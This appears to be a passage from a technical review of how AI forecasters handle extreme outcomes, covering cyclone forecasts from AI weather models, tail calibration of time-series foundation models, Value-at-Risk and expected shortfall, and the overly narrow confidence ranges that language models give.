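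Sun and colleagues trained five versions of FourCastNet, an AI model that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data, while others were trained without any samples containing a major tropical cyclone (Category 3 to 5), either worldwide or in one region. They then tested the models on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The researchers' lab, envfluids, reports that the model could not forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data, but showed promise in forecasting strong storms in one region after training on strong storms in another.

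This experiment is better evidence of a limit than the comparisons with HRES, because compression affects every version of FourCastNet, so the differences between versions must come from the missing storms. But it covers one older model that gives single forecasts, and it removed a whole class of storms that real training data include. The result for separate regions also suggests that local records may be easier to predict than they seem, because a model may have seen similar weather elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because it resembled past extremes in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* studies that case.

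### AI ensembles and cyclone winds

AI ensembles forecast the paths of cyclones better than their strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested several of these ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could score from 2025, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. The operational version of GenCast did so for 78%.

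In the first days and at intermediate lead times, both AI ensembles forecast peak winds that were too weak. Their members were also too similar to one another, and the actual wind was too often stronger than any member had forecast. The physics-based ensemble's peak winds stayed within 10% of the reference on average, although its members differed too much from one another.

The weak winds partly result from how the researchers chose the storms. They picked cyclones they knew had reached hurricane strength, and started each forecast 12 hours before the first wind report. Many weak disturbances never become hurricanes, so a perfect ensemble would include some weak outcomes, and its average peak wind would be too low for the storms that did intensify. Chalumeau and colleagues acknowledge that their test on selected storms can't show whether the models give cyclones the right probability. But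 selection alone doesn't explain the difference between the models, because the physics-based ensemble was tested on the same storms.

The AI ensembles' storms may also be too weak because of the training data. ERA5 understates cyclone winds even more than the AI ensembles do. Both ensembles trained first on ERA5 and then, more briefly, on the operational analysis, but their peak winds and central pressures still looked more like those in ERA5. They did reproduce the link between strong wind and low pressure, with a rank correlation of about −0.83 compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis. This realistic relationship makes it more promising to correct the storms' intensity after training.

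*TCBench* (2026), a benchmark for cyclone forecasts, also points to the training data. It found that global models, both AI and physics-based, forecast intensity poorly and that most could barely predict when a storm would strengthen rapidly. Correcting Pangu-Weather's output made its intensity forecasts match or beat those of much more sophisticated models. An AI model trained specifically on extreme events did significantly better than models trained only on global weather.

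*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a model built in this way and trained on global analyses and a database of historical cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, intensity and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made a day or more later. Its inputs are far coarser than those of regional hurricane models. Coarse inputs therefore don't prevent an AI model from forecasting strong winds if its training data include realistic intensities.

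### Where the two sides agree, and what remains untested

Both sides accept that single forecasts from AI models contain too few records, and neither recommends replacing physics-based models. Zhang said in KIT's *Physics-based Weather Models More Reliable Than AI for Extreme Events* (2026), "For high-risk applications, one should not rely solely on AI". Wessel and colleagues say that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation, but that any such limits didn't make AI ensembles worse than the physics-based one on record heat. Most AI models also depend on physics-based systems for the analyses they start from.

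Zhang and colleagues expected AI ensembles to have similar difficulty with records, because they learn from the same history. The 2022 heat results don't fit that expectation, but they cover only one variable in one year. None of these studies tests whether AI ensembles give the right probabilities for record cold or record wind over land. Temperature is one of the easier cases because it varies smoothly from place to place. Wind has sharper peaks, and the cyclone results suggest that AI ensembles may understate them.

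Rain is harder still to judge because ERA5's rainfall has large regional biases, which is why Zhang and colleagues left it out. GraphCast's lead over HRES on rain records in *Towards Fair Comparisons* depends on ERA5 rainfall and on the coarse grid. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) made ensembles by adding small disturbances to the starting conditions of three single-forecast AI models. These ensembles captured extreme temperatures better than extreme rain, and scored worse overall than both ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and its AI ensemble, which was trained to produce probabilities directly.

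No study has yet tested the claim of a soft cap directly on an AI ensemble. Researchers could do so by calculating the occurrence ratio at thresholds one, two and three degrees above the old record. If the models had a cap, the ratio would climb as the threshold rose. The test would need many years of forecasts because so few places break a record by three degrees.

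## How well do general-purpose AI forecasters cover extreme outcomes?

People who have no model of their own for judging a risk sometimes use a time-series foundation model, which forecasts any series from its past values, or ask a language model for a number and a range. The time-series models are mostly well calibrated for ordinary outcomes, but some can't forecast anything rarer than the outermost 10%. Language models give ranges that are too narrow, and asking for a higher confidence level helps much less than it should.

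### Time-series models in the ordinary range

*Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, tested five foundation models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. It compared them with ARIMA, a classical statistical method, and N-BEATS, a neural network, both fitted to each dataset.

Each model predicted nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%. The researchers compared the share of outcomes that fell below each quantile with the stated level. If 17% of outcomes fall below the 10% quantile, the error is 7 percentage points. The table shows the average error over the nine quantiles for four of the six datasets.

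| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews per hour | 1.2–1.5 points | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales per day | 3.1–5.2 points | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose | 3.1–5.0 points | 9.2 | 14.1 |
| Patents per month | 15.4–25.9 points | 24.2 | 24.7 |

A forecaster's error can be large because it is overconfident or because it is too cautious, so Adler and colleagues also checked how many outcomes fell within the middle range of each forecast. Every model was overconfident on patents. On the other datasets, the foundation models as a group were neither overconfident nor too cautious, while ARIMA and N-BEATS were too cautious.

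Forecasts further ahead were worse. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 forecast a limited number of steps at a time, then use those forecasts as data for the next block. All three were overconfident over 256 steps. *TinyCast* (2026) describes the cause in a small model that feeds back only its median. Each new block starts from a single path, so the ranges don't widen as uncertainty builds up.

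None of these tests goes far into the tail. Even the extra analysis of tails in *Beyond Accuracy* stops at the 10% and 90% quantiles, and the researchers recommend that future work look at 0.1% and 99.9%. The river with heavy-tailed surprises shows how much a check on nine quantiles can miss. Suppose a forecaster describes those surprises with a normal curve whose 10% and 90% quantiles are exactly right:

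| Stated quantile | Height above the prediction | How often the river is higher |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.57 m | 10% |
| 99% | 1.03 m | 2.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.37 m | 1.4% |

The true 99.9% quantile is 3.54 m above the prediction. Yet this forecaster's average error over the nine quantiles is 1.3 points, matching the best scores in the study.

Adler and colleagues also retrained the models to output different kinds of distribution. Normal curves were consistently too wide, while quantiles, Student's t curves and mixtures did about equally well. Heavy-tailed data would produce this result. Similarly, the normal curve fitted by likelihood to the river's surprises was too wide in the middle.

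### Asking for the 1% quantile

Some general-purpose forecasters have no output for the 1% quantile. According to *t0* (2026), TiRex outputs only nine quantiles, the lowest at 10%, and its software answers any request below 10% with the 10% quantile. The released version of the paper's own model did the same. In tests on GIFT-Eval, a public benchmark, outcomes fell below the value returned as the 1% quantile 9.9% of the time. Extrapolating the tails of the paper's model roughly halved its loss at the 1% and 99% levels.

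Other models can forecast further into the tails. Toto, another foundation model, draws 256 simulated outcomes, so its 1% quantile depends on the two or three lowest. Amazon's Chronos-2 instead learns 21 quantile levels directly, from 1% to 99% (*Chronos-2*, 2025).

Benchmarks can hide this difference. One common interval score needs the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. *TinyCast* notes that when a model provides only nine quantiles, the scoring software extrapolates these two, so the score depends partly on the software's extrapolation.

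*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) checked forecasts at the 1% and 99% levels. Chronos-2 and a version of Moirai did well. For Sundial and Chronos-T5, a version of the original Chronos, outcomes fell below the predicted 1% level more than 11% of the time. The paper also finds that the better models' errors shrink towards the tails, but errors measured in percentage points have less room to be large there. A forecaster who states 1% when the true probability is 2% is off by only one point but understates the risk by half.

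A later paper on Amazon's model, *Chronos-2* (2026), reports the best score in 23 of 24 comparisons on 90%, 95% and 98% intervals. That score rewards narrow intervals as well as calibrated ones. Adler and colleagues found that scores of this kind can mostly track the accuracy of the median. One such score ranked ARIMA first on the glucose data, although ARIMA had the worst calibration of all seven models. Chronos-2's lead is therefore weaker evidence of calibration than the direct check. Neither kind of test covers tail probabilities below 1%, so a user who needs the 1-in-1,000 outcome still has to fit a tail.

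### Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall

Banks need forecasts at these levels. Value-at-Risk (VaR) is a low quantile of a portfolio's return. Analysts call a day with a worse return a violation, and expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss on violation days.

A point forecast of the return carries almost no information about the size of extreme losses, because the expected return stays close to zero both in calm markets and in a crisis. *Time-Series Foundation AI Model for Value-at-Risk Forecasting* (Goel, Pasricha and Kanniainen, 2024) uses 19 years of daily returns on 91 large companies. The typical company gained 0.03% a day on average, but its 1% VaR, the loss exceeded on 1% of days, was 4.8%. If the expected return is 0.03% every day and returns are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1% in calm markets and 3% in a crisis, the 1% VaR is a loss of 2.3% on a calm day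 and 6.9% in the crisis. Foundation models can't solve this by predicting returns better. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (2025), models used without further training had negative out-of-sample R² on daily returns, meaning that their squared error was larger than a trivial benchmark's.

VaR has its own blind spot, because it ignores how bad the losses beyond it are. The table compares two portfolios whose returns average zero and have a standard deviation of 1%:

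| Distribution of returns | 2.5% VaR | 2.5% ES | 1% VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.96% loss | 2.34% loss | 2.33% loss |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 1.84% loss | 2.91% loss | 2.62% loss |

By the 2.5% VaR, the heavy-tailed portfolio looks slightly safer, but its losses beyond that point are about a quarter larger.

VaR can also make diversification seem to add risk. Suppose each of two independent loans has a 2% chance of losing $100. The 2.5% VaR of each is zero, but together they have a 4% chance of at least one loss, so their joint VaR is $100. ES avoids this problem because it is $80 for each loan and about $102 for the two together, less than the $160 sum. *Finite-Sample Conformal Risk Bounds for Joint Value-at-Risk and Expected-Shortfall Forecasting* (Ye, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the international Basel rules for bank capital moved from the 1% VaR to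 the 2.5% ES in 2019. For normal returns the two are almost equal, as the table shows.

### Why expected shortfall needs a partner

No scoring rule for expected shortfall (ES) alone always gives the true value the best expected score. Suppose one did, and define ES as the average loss over the worst 10% of days. Portfolio A loses $10 every day, so its ES is $10. Portfolio B loses $20 on 5% of days and nothing otherwise, so its ES is also $10. The best forecast for each would then be $10.

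Now suppose a coin toss decides each day which portfolio the bank holds, and the forecaster can't see the result. The average score is the average of the scores under A and B. Since $10 is best for both, it also gives the best average score. But the true ES is $12.50, because the worst 10% of days now consist of 2.5% of all days with a $20 loss and 7.5% with a $10 loss. *What is the best risk measure in practice?* (2013) traces the problem to the fact that mixing two distributions with the same ES can change the ES.

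The contradiction disappears if the forecaster also reports the VaR. The 10% VaR is a $10 loss for A and zero for B, so the same report is no longer best for both portfolios. Once the VaR is fixed, ES is the mean of the losses beyond it, and means are easy to score. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) compares competing forecasts by scoring VaR and ES together.

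### TimesFM on large companies

Goel and colleagues tested Google's TimesFM on their 91 companies and the S&P 100 index. The released model gives no quantile below 10%, and its developers say they haven't calibrated its quantiles after training. The researchers therefore fine-tuned it on the first ten years of returns to output the 1%, 2.5%, 5% and 10% quantiles, and tested it on the remaining 2,268 trading days.

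The competing methods included GARCH and historical simulation based on the last 512 returns. The strongest was GAS, which updates the VaR directly after each day's return. The table shows results for the 1% VaR, and its last two columns count how many of the 92 series passed a test at the 5% level. A perfect forecaster would pass on about 87 of them.

| Forecast | Average quantile loss | Right number of violations | Violations unpredictable |
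|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned TimesFM | 0.062 | 65 | 40 |
| GAS | 0.062 | 56 | 43 |
| Historical simulation | 0.068 | 64 | 3 |
| GARCH with a normal curve | 0.070 | 11 | 6 |

Fine-tuned TimesFM matched the best specialised method, which is impressive for a model whose original training data included no financial series. But for more than half the series, both methods' violations followed a pattern that a better forecast could have used. Historical simulation produced about the right number of violations but reacted too slowly to crises.

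The released model was competitive only on the 10% VaR, where its quantile loss was 0.300, compared with 0.297 after fine-tuning, 0.294 for GAS and 0.308 for historical simulation. But it had the right number of violations for only 24 series, compared with 91 after fine-tuning. Its forecasts seem to have already captured most of the useful information but set the quantile at the wrong level, which is the kind of error a correction after training can remove.

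The test included only companies that belonged to the index in 2023 and had data for all 19 years, so none of them had collapsed. Their shares also tend to fall together in a crash, but the paper's comparisons of violation counts treat the companies as independent. The study didn't test ES.

### Chronos-2 and conformal correction

Jheng, Tak and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Manage Risk?*, tested Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2.0, without fine-tuning, on five stock indices and five exchange rates from Central and Eastern Europe between 2018 and 2025. Under the Basel "traffic light" system, a model is in the green zone if it has at most four violations of its 1% VaR in 250 trading days. Chronos-2 was in the green zone 90% of the time, the same as a GARCH model.

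Much of this result comes from a fitted curve, because the researchers fit a Student's t curve to nine quantiles each from Chronos-2 and TimesFM and read the 1% VaR off it. They treat Chronos-2 as having nine quantiles, although its developers list 21.

They then applied conformal correction, shifting each forecast by an amount learned from the previous 250 days of errors. This raised the green-zone rate of Chronos-2 to 96.7%, the highest in the study. The violation rates, averaged over the ten series, look less favourable:

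| Model | Before correction (range) | After correction (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.1% (0.5–2.5%) | 1.6% (0.6–3.6%) |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 1.4% (0.7–2.3%) | 1.6% (1.4–2.0%) |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.5% (0.8–4.0%) | 1.4% (1.3–1.6%) |
| GARCH | 1.6% (1.1–1.8%) | – |

The correction made TimesFM and Moirai much more consistent across markets, but all three models still had about 1.5 times as many violations as intended. One likely reason is that the calibration set was small. A limit based on 250 past errors has to use the second-lowest error to hold at least 99% of the time. The plain 1% quantile, which common software places between the third- and fourth-lowest errors, would produce violations on about 1.4% of days even if markets never changed.

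The corrected Chronos-2 results may also come from a very short test. Its five exchange-rate figures each match one, two, four or six violations in 167 days, although the full test period has about 2,000 days.

The ES statistic is zero when the losses beyond the VaR add up to what the forecasts implied, and negative when they add up to more. Before correction it averaged −0.71 for Chronos-2, −0.84 for TimesFM and −1.18 for Moirai, all worse than GARCH at −0.44. The Chronos-2 average comes almost entirely from one series, which scored −7.08, while the other nine average almost exactly zero. After correction, Chronos-2 reached 0.23, but TimesFM (−0.65) and Moirai (−0.55) were still worse than GARCH. The data also include one-day moves of about 40% in the exchange rate between the dollar and the Bulgarian lev, which look like recording errors because the lev was pegged to the euro throughout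 the period.

Conformal correction suits VaR better than ES because each return can be checked against the VaR, but a single day's return can't show whether an average was right. Ye and colleagues address this by measuring the size of each violation relative to the predicted gap between VaR and ES, and counting that along with the violation itself. They then shift both forecasts by the same amount until the average of this measure is within a set limit. On exchange rates, Bitcoin and other financial series, violations occurred 2.51% of the time against a target of 2.5%. The joint score for VaR and ES was 0.431, against 0.439 for the closest competing method, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Because the shift doesn't change the gap between the two forecasts, ES stays too close to VaR if the original model's tail is too light.

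### Ranges from language models

A user can also ask a language model for a range that should contain the answer with, say, 90% probability. Coverage is the share of answers that fall inside such ranges. Epstein and colleagues measured it with FermiEval, a set of estimation questions from Science Olympiad contests, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers given as powers of ten. Across three small commercial models, ranges that should have contained the answer 99% of the time did so about 65% of the time.

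The researchers also built ranges for GPT-4o-mini from the probabilities that it gave to each possible answer:

| Stated confidence | Coverage of the range the model wrote | Coverage of the range built from its probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% |
| 95% | 59% | 89% |
| 99% | 64% | 90% |

The ranges the models wrote at the 99% level contained the correct answer barely more often than those at the 90% level. Conformal correction, calibrated on 500 other questions, brought coverage close to the stated level for all three models. The corrected ranges were wider, but at the 99% level they scored 59% better on average on a measure that penalises both width and misses. Some of the original shortfall in coverage could come from mistakes in the contest's answer key, which would lower any model's coverage.

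Qin and Andriushchenko tested eleven newer, larger models in April 2026 on 1,000 questions about quantities in the news, with answers dated from September 2025 to January 2026. The models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a range meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time. Every model's ranges contained it less often than that.

| Model | Coverage of 90% ranges |
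|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

With 1,000 questions, chance can move a figure by about 2.5 points either way. That is too little to explain the shortfalls, but it leaves the order among the leaders uncertain. Some questions were also easier than true forecasts. One published example was how much climate finance rich countries agreed to provide each year by 2035, which governments had settled in November 2024.

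The models gave wider ranges when their estimates were further off, so the width of a range was a partial guide to how far off the estimate was likely to be. They also gave wider ranges when asked for 95% instead of 80%, but not by enough, and coverage fell further short at higher stated levels. When the prompt didn't name a level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%. A reader who treated those ranges as near-certain would be wrong about a third of the time.

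More reasoning helped some models. In a version of the test without search, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% to 73% when reasoning effort went from low to high, while GPT-5.1 stayed between 76% and 78% at every setting. Search helped the weaker models most.

Coverage also fell as the true answer got larger. Most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, and below 65% for answers above 100,000. This comparison groups questions by outcome, so even a perfect forecaster would lose some coverage in the top group. The loss would probably be small, because the rough size of most of these quantities is known in advance.

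Newer models generally had better coverage than older ones from the same company, so the latest may do better than these figures. Two later tests found large shortfalls. In *CausalDS* (2026), published in July, twelve models analysed datasets to estimate the effect of one variable on another, and their 95% ranges contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. In 72% of the misses, the range was centred in about the right place but was too narrow, and widening all the ranges uniformly could often fix this. In October, *Predictive Credit* (2026) reported that 80% ranges for the results of machine learning experiments contained only 46% to 54% of the outcomes. Giving the forecaster extra explanatory material made the ranges about 21% wider, but coverage stayed far below 80%.

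Even a 90% range that contained 90% of outcomes would leave 5% on each side. None of these tests shows whether a language model can tell a 1-in-100 outcome from a 1-in-1,000 one, and the flat coverage in FermiEval suggests that the small models could not.

### Why might the stated ranges be too narrow?

Developers first train language models to predict the next piece of text, using a loss that rewards assigning the right probability to every possible continuation. A model trained this way can learn a whole distribution of answers. But when the text contains a range, training rewards the model for predicting the range a writer would give, whether or not that range contains the truth. If people usually write ranges that are too narrow, a very good text predictor will too.

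This explanation is a conjecture. The GPT-4o-mini results fit it, since the model's probabilities gave much better coverage than its written ranges. But the results aren't conclusive, because the method used only the 20 most likely answers, and the training chat models receive after the text-prediction stage may change how confident their answers sound. Adler and colleagues offer a related explanation for time-series models, which they think avoid overconfidence because developers train them directly on a quantile loss.

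Epstein and colleagues propose a different cause, which they call the perception tunnel. They assume that the model has a full distribution for the answer but bases each response on a random slice of it, as if the slice were the whole. If every slice holds 65% of the probability and the full distribution is calibrated, a 90% range would cover 0.90 × 65%, or 59%, while 95% and 99% ranges would cover 62% and 64%. GPT-4o-mini's coverage at these levels is close to this, at 63%, 59% and 64%, but any model whose ranges didn't depend on the requested level would give similar results.

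The hypothesis makes a sharper prediction about repeated answers. With 65% slices, the lower end of a 90% range could fall anywhere from the 3.25% quantile of the full distribution to the 38.25% quantile, depending on the slice. To recover the full range, a user would:

1. Ask the same question many times and record both ends of each range.
2. Take the 5% quantile of the lower ends. Under the hypothesis, it lies 5% of the way from 3.25% to 38.25%, which is exactly the 5% quantile of the full distribution.
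3. Take the 95% quantile of the upper ends, which recovers the 95% quantile in the same way.

Epstein and colleagues prove that this works for slices of any size. If the hypothesis is right and the model's full distribution is calibrated, the combined ranges should reach 90% coverage. If the model gives nearly the same narrow range every time, combining the ranges will change little and the hypothesis is wrong. The researchers report no such experiment, and they dropped a related method because repeated sampling takes too much computation.

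They also describe a version of the idea for models that reason before answering. A model estimating the number of piano tuners in a city might begin by assuming that one household in 20 owns a piano. Its final range then reflects only the uncertainty left after that assumption. Other attempts might start from one in 10 or one in 50, so pooling many attempts would restore some of the missing width.

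Qin and Andriushchenko suggest the more direct remedy of training the model further with their interval score as the reward. The score is proper, so this would reward ranges that reflect the model's actual uncertainty.
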